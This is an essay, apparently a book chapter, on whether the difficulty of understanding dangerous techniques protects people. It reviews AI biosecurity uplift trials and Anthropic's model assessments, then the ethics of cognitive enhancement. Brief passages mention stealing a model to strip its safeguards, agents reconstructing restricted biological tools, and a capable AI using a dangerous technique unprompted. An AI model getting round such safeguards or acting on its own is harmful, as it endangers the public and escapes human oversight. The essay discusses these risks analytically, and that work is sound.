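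Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Explaining why would have spread the secret, but few would have listened without an explanation. Students would eventually have worked out the method themselves. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom concluded that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

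He left open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His example shows that difficulty can protect people, but the difficulty he described is mostly in getting the materials, not in understanding the weapon. A physicist who understands every part of a bomb may still be unable to get the plutonium to build it, just as a toddler who understands how a bottle cap works may be too weak to open it.

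### The argument from scarce skill

For other techniques, understanding may be a larger part of the obstacle. The argument that this protects people runs as follows.

1. A technique for killing large numbers of people requires understanding that takes years to acquire.
2. Few people have that understanding.
3. Very few people want to kill on that scale.
4. The number who have both the understanding and the wish is therefore close to zero.

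Bostrom called the people in the third step the "apocalyptic residual". How many of them are also capable is roughly a product:

expected number = people able × share willing

Suppose one person in a million is willing, regardless of training. The last column below gives the chance that at least one person is both able and willing.

| People able | Expected number able and willing | Chance of at least one |
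|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | virtually certain |

In this example, the danger grows without anyone becoming more malicious, because the required skill has fallen far enough that people who were always willing to do harm are now able to.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and skill and willingness may not be independent. Years of training might screen out some dangerous people and give others a career to lose. If only one expert in ten million were willing, the expected number in the first row would be 0.001, and the number in the second row would be about a thousand times as large, instead of a hundred. But people who strongly want to do harm may also seek out the skill. Bostrom notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

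Even people who have the knowledge and are willing to use it may fail. Abi Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a biological weapon requires many steps, all of which must succeed. With seven steps and a 50 percent chance at each, the chance of completing them all is (1/2)⁷, or under 1 percent. She argues that help with a few of the steps would leave the overall odds of success extremely low.

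Help that made two of the seven steps certain would still quadruple the chance of success, to about 3 percent. The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts at each, the chance of completing all seven rises to about 39 percent. But understanding matters most after a failed attempt, because a person can only use a second attempt if they notice that the first one failed, and they may repeat the same mistake if they don't know why it failed.

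### Following instructions and getting help

Many people use techniques they don't understand, so the first step of the argument is wrong to assume that use requires understanding. The Tukanoan women who prepare manioc safely don't need to know what cyanide is. A recipe lets people benefit from understanding that only its author had, and weapons can be made from recipes too.

However, recipes often leave out a good deal. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that published instructions for most of the relevant biological techniques have existed for decades, but that biologists learn to carry them out through practice, failure and guidance from someone more experienced. Such know-how is called tacit knowledge because people find it hard to put into words.

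Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that novices can learn simple manual techniques in days or weeks but need years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest routes to misuse may not require it. Part of their evidence is that thousands of students, some still at school, learn basic laboratory work every year. Most of those students have teachers, though, unlike a lone novice.

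A more capable mind might take the teacher's place. It could explain a step, suggest why an attempt failed and decide what to try next, so the person would only need to follow its instructions. Researchers can test whether language models can do this for novices.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest such trial in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

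Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial did not find that models helped, but it couldn't rule out that they more than doubled the success rate.

The researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

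Partial progress is more informative because more participants made some. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model they chose after seeing the results, which combined all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Participants who had language models lost some confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while the others became more convinced that the models would have helped.

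Success in the trial would not have made anyone capable of an attack. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, and they split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine.

### Whether the novices or the models lacked understanding

The low success rates could mean that laboratory work depends on skills no text can teach, or that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for evidence in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, and that only 29 people used a correct combination and method in their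 final attempt.

Twelve people completed the task. That is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29, so poor hand skills seem to explain less of the failure than they first appeared to. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The barrier in 2025 therefore seems to have been partly that the models didn't understand the task well enough either.

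The novices' own limits mattered too. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems that involved no laboratory work. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often did better alone. On one test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22 percent on average, novices with models 28 percent, and the latest models alone between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

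If novices score half as well as the model they are consulting, they must be asking the wrong questions or rejecting good answers. Their lack of understanding then still gives some protection, but that protection would end if they handed the whole problem to the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

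### Reports on later models

The models in Hong's trial were more than a year old by late 2026. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts even a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether the model had reached CB-1, but treated it as if it had. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models had.

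One of its exercises had the beneficial aim of protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but with only six teams the evidence is weak. If all six had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance.

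The same assessment describes weaknesses that matter to people who can't check a model's work. In chemistry, the model presented quantities with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source or made them up, and users could tell the difference only by recalculating them. In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps.

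In September Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside group, objected in its review that the judgement about CB-2 depended mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts.

Newer trials have not settled what novices can do in a laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with the help of either the company's model or a rival one. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results, so the best experimental evidence comes from models whose developers have since built better ones.

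Future systems may also reduce the laboratory work that people must do by hand. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a language model wrote instructions for a routine laboratory task and had a robot carry them out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments. People built and supplied the laboratory and had to step in when some equipment failed, so it still depends on expertise, but the person making the request no longer has to provide it. Turner stresses that the underlying study does not show that novices could do dangerous work this way.

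### What the same difficulty costs

Difficulty hinders doctors as well as attackers. The experts who graded Anthropic's crop exercise estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams produced them in 16 hours. Faster research of that kind could lead to earlier treatments. Knowing how a disease spreads also helps people recognise an outbreak and warn others. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

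Bostrom describes a period of vulnerability that starts when a destructive technique becomes available and ends when people can afford to prevent the damage, if they ever can. Difficulty can delay both the attack and the defence, so it can postpone the end of that period as well as its start. Which effect matters more depends on the technique. A vaccine helps only after people have tested, manufactured and distributed it, so the attacker could still have an advantage for a while even if both sides' research were equally fast.

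Unlike a lone attacker, defenders can work openly, share results and ask for official access to restricted tools. Anthropic, for example, blocks some advanced biological requests for ordinary users but allows vetted researchers to make them. Such a rule can sometimes stop a terrorist without stopping a vaccine laboratory, whereas a limit on human understanding would hinder both.

### When only humans face the barrier

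If a technique is too hard for almost any person to work out but easy for a more capable mind, its difficulty does little to protect people from one another. They are safe only if nobody can consult that mind, or if it refuses to help with the technique.

Safeguards on AI models and secrecy about biological tools can both fail. Anthropic thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model, though it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority. Some developers of specialised biological software publish only part of their methods, in some cases to limit misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such software from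 limited information, and warns that if they can, they may undermine this safeguard.

A capable system might also use a dangerous technique on its own, without a malicious person asking it to. Human ignorance wouldn't stop it and might make things worse, because people who can't follow what the system is doing are less likely to notice the danger in time.

Barriers that don't depend on anyone's understanding are more durable. A bomb needs plutonium no matter who designs it, although a more capable mind might find an easier way to make plutonium, or a weapon that doesn't need it. Difficulty can protect us only while every mind that might use a dangerous technique, or help with it, finds it hard to understand.

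## Whether the limits should be kept

A safe pill that improved everyone's understanding would help people design vaccines, but also help a few of them design weapons. Someone who would refuse the pill for that reason thinks the present limit is worth keeping. They may be right about the danger, or they may just prefer the amount of understanding they are used to.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for the way things already are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable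 service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it and only 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service. The two groups may have had different needs, but those needs probably didn't match their existing service so closely.

Bostrom and Ord suspect that the same bias affects opinions about making people more intelligent. Their reversal test applies when someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad overall. If that person thinks decreasing it would also be bad, they have to explain why the present amount is better than both a little more and a little less. Most quantities could take many values, and few of those values are better than all their neighbours, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were.

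Working memory holds about four chunks. Someone who thinks holding five would be harmful has to explain why four is best, since hardly anyone would choose to hold only three. Kareev's argument that small samples make correlations easier to notice doesn't explain this, because it supports three over four as much as four over five. People with more working memory also tend to do better on many mental tests, which is not what one would expect if more were harmful.

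The test is less informative about large changes. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best one than a narrow range. Someone could therefore welcome a fifth chunk and still doubt that forty would be an improvement. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think.

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present value:

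- Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- Changing may cost more than it is worth. The metric system is better than American units, but the United States might still lose by switching.
- The change may be too risky.
- Some philosophers think we have a duty to benefit only people who will exist anyway, which would give us no general reason to create more intelligent people.

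The argument from risk is the most relevant to a protective limit. Bostrom and Ord reply that the unknown consequences could also be much better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music. Greater intelligence might also help people survive dangers such as pandemics.

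This reply is persuasive about ordinary gains and losses, but some losses would be permanent. If the urn of inventions contains a black ball, drawing it sooner could end civilisation before people enjoyed the benefits of faster discovery. A natural disaster that people failed to understand in time could also end civilisation, so we would need to know which danger was greater. Someone who thinks discovery is already too fast can pass the reversal test by agreeing that slightly less capable people would be safer, but they then have to accept slower progress in medicine too.

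### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's second test uses a story in which both keeping and changing the present level require a decision.

1. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. It seems right to use it.
2. Years later the poison is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning.
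3. They could prevent this by adding more poison to the water. That seems absurd.
4. If they do nothing, they end up where they would have been if they had used the therapy without any poisoning. If that outcome is good in the story, there is a strong case for using the therapy in a world without the poison.

Our reluctance to add poison already reflects the difficulties of adjusting to greater intelligence. But it might also come from a belief that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Bostrom and Ord restrict their argument to consequences and accept that there may be other moral differences between the cases. We could avoid this complication by imagining a harmless filter that would remove the last of the poison if someone approved it. A person who feared more capable minds would have a reason to refuse, but most people would probably still approve it.

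The years of treatment would show whether the therapy was medically safe, but not what people would do with greater intelligence, because the poison had been cancelling the therapy's effect. The story therefore leaves the danger from new weapons as uncertain as before. It makes people consider whether they fear that danger enough to keep a population brain-damaged.

### Why evolution hasn't made people smarter

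If greater intelligence would be so useful, it is puzzling that people don't already have it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg) proposed that anyone who wants to improve on human biology should first try to explain why evolution hasn't. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives three kinds of explanation.

A bigger or busier brain might have done our ancestors more harm than good. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce. A large head was also dangerous at birth before doctors could perform caesarean sections. These conditions may have changed, and people in rich countries might now need only a few extra meals to support such a brain.

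Evolution may not favour what we value. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they make anyone happy. Defeated enemies might have come back and killed the person who spared them, so extreme compassion could have put that person at a disadvantage even if it benefited everyone else.

Evolution may also have been unable to remove these limits. It cannot plan ahead, so it may never produce a trait that is useful only when complete. It can also be very slow. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a recessive mutation, which has an effect only in people who inherit two copies. If it increases fitness by 0.1 percent and starts at a frequency of 0.01 percent, it takes 9,200 generations to reach half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed.

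If none of these explanations fits, they advise caution, because the improvement may have a hidden drawback. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are an example, since sleep has functions that scientists don't fully understand.

The same explanations can be applied, roughly, to the limits that are supposed to protect us.

| Limit | Most likely explanation | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Small working memory | Conditions have changed | The energy it saved matters less now |
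| Missing concepts, if there are any | Evolution could not get there, or the cost was too high | Any protection is accidental |
| Weak feeling for large numbers of victims | Evolution's ends are not ours | It may have helped our ancestors, but it harms the victims |
| Difficulty judging a rapid series of claims | Conditions have changed | Our ancestors never met a persuader that could write so fast |
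| Difficulty designing weapons of mass destruction | Conditions have changed | Our ancestors had no such weapons for evolution to protect them from |

Kant's claim that our ignorance of God is wisely adapted to morality does not belong in the table, because he was not making a claim about survival.

All of these explanations could be true even if our ancestors were never harmed by understanding more, which makes it less likely that the limits evolved to protect people from knowledge. Evolutionary evidence is also a poor guide to new dangers. It can show that a larger memory is unlikely to have hidden biological drawbacks, but not that people would use it safely.

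### Trade-offs in attention and memory

Some psychologists think many attempts to improve the mind will fail because its abilities are already compromises between competing needs. With attention, for example, people need to concentrate on a task but also to know when to give up and try something else.

Suppose someone is picking berries. After t minutes at a bush they have picked a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its fruit, so each minute yields less than the last. Walking to the next bush takes five minutes.

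| Minutes at each bush | Share of the fruit picked | Bushes' worth of fruit per minute, including the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.075 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.104 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.067 |

A drug that made someone stay for three minutes instead of one would help, but one that made them stay for ten minutes instead of three would leave them with less fruit than someone who left after one minute. A stimulant could therefore help people who are easily distracted and hinder people who already concentrate well.

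Some experiments have found this pattern. In 2005 Delia Randall and colleagues reported that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only in volunteers with lower IQs. In a preliminary 2009 study, Martha Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamines and asked them to find a word that links several others. The drug improved the performance of people who usually did badly and worsened that of people who usually did well.

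Chance can produce a similar pattern. People who score very well on one test were probably a little lucky, so they tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if a drug does nothing. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2023. They gave volunteers stimulants or a placebo and asked them to pack the most valuable items they could into a knapsack with a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer but packed less value on average. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, whereas luck alone would only bring them back to the average.

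Improving one ability can also harm another. High doses of caffeine often make people anxious and less able to control fine movements. Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed limitless, complained that he had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. Bostrom and colleagues mention some evidence from animals too. Mice that scientists had genetically engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain.

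These results are a good reason to test drugs and genetic changes carefully, and on people of different abilities. They are not evidence that understanding more is harmful, because the mice's pain did not come from anything they remembered. People can also avoid many of these side effects by using scaffolding such as a notebook, which improves memory without changing the brain's chemistry.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

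The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes large improvements even if they have no medical side effects. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement, which raises an ability to a level within or close to what is now possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which would raise it far beyond that. Making an athlete as fast as Usain Bolt would be moderate enhancement, while making one fast enough to outrun a cheetah would be radical.

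Agar thinks that experiences and ways of life can be valuable to members of one species but not to members of another, and that people should judge enhancement by human values. By that standard, he argues, the losses from radical enhancement would outweigh the benefits. Someone whose mind had changed enormously might find their old friendships and achievements boring, and might lose so much connection with their past that the earlier person had in effect ceased to exist. The new person's contentment would not make up for this, because the decision belongs to the person who exists now.

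He also worries that radical enhancement could harm people who are not enhanced. Enhanced scientists might make discoveries that ordinary scientists could not understand, which would deprive them of much of what makes their work worthwhile. Enhanced people might also treat the unenhanced as people now treat animals, for example by using them in medical experiments.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, agrees with Agar that people have to choose by the values they have now, but points out that human values need not include staying human. People have long resented the limits on their lives and abilities, and wanting to overcome those limits may be as human as anything Agar wants to preserve. Blackford also notes that our present values include some openness to change. As Bostrom and Ord observe, children's minds change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

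That reply weakens the claim that radical enhancement must conflict with human values, but it doesn't remove the risk to any one person. Unlike someone who is radically enhanced all at once, a child grows up gradually, among people who have already done so. Blackford concludes that there is some reason to proceed in small steps. Each generation could improve its abilities moderately, see what happened and decide whether to continue. Nobody would have to lose their own past all at once, but people might still end up with values that the first generation would have hated, because each generation would judge by standards that the previous steps had changed.

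Agar's worry about science applies even if nobody enhances themselves. Machines have already produced proofs that no human fully understands, and refusing to enhance human minds will not make those proofs easier to follow. The philosopher Jonathan Glover suggested in 1984 that people might one day reach a limit to their ability to understand the universe, and that our descendants might be grateful if we had already raised it. If more capable machines will exist anyway, moderate enhancement might preserve more of what Agar values in science than leaving our minds as they are.

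### Leaving, relying on and imposing a limit

People can leave a limit in place without believing that it protects them. Someone might turn down a memory drug because it is expensive or because nobody has tested it for long enough. They can change their mind later, and they don't prevent anyone else from taking it.

People rely on a limit when they neglect other precautions because of it. For example, a government might leave dangerous materials unguarded because it assumes that nobody could work out how to use them. This is reasonable only if the limit is a safeguard, whereas locking the materials away is useful even if someone could work out how to use them.

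Imposing a limit means making people unable to understand something they otherwise could. Poisoning the water supply would be an extreme case. It would harm everyone, including people who would never have misused their intelligence, and some of the damage might be permanent. It also wouldn't stop machines, since the poison wouldn't affect them.

Restricting dangerous information is less drastic than deliberately limiting people's ability to understand it. When an AI company blocks some biological requests, most users can learn less from its system, but their ability to understand is unchanged, and anyone who thinks the rule is too strict can argue against it. A person whose mind had been deliberately limited might not understand what they had lost well enough to object.
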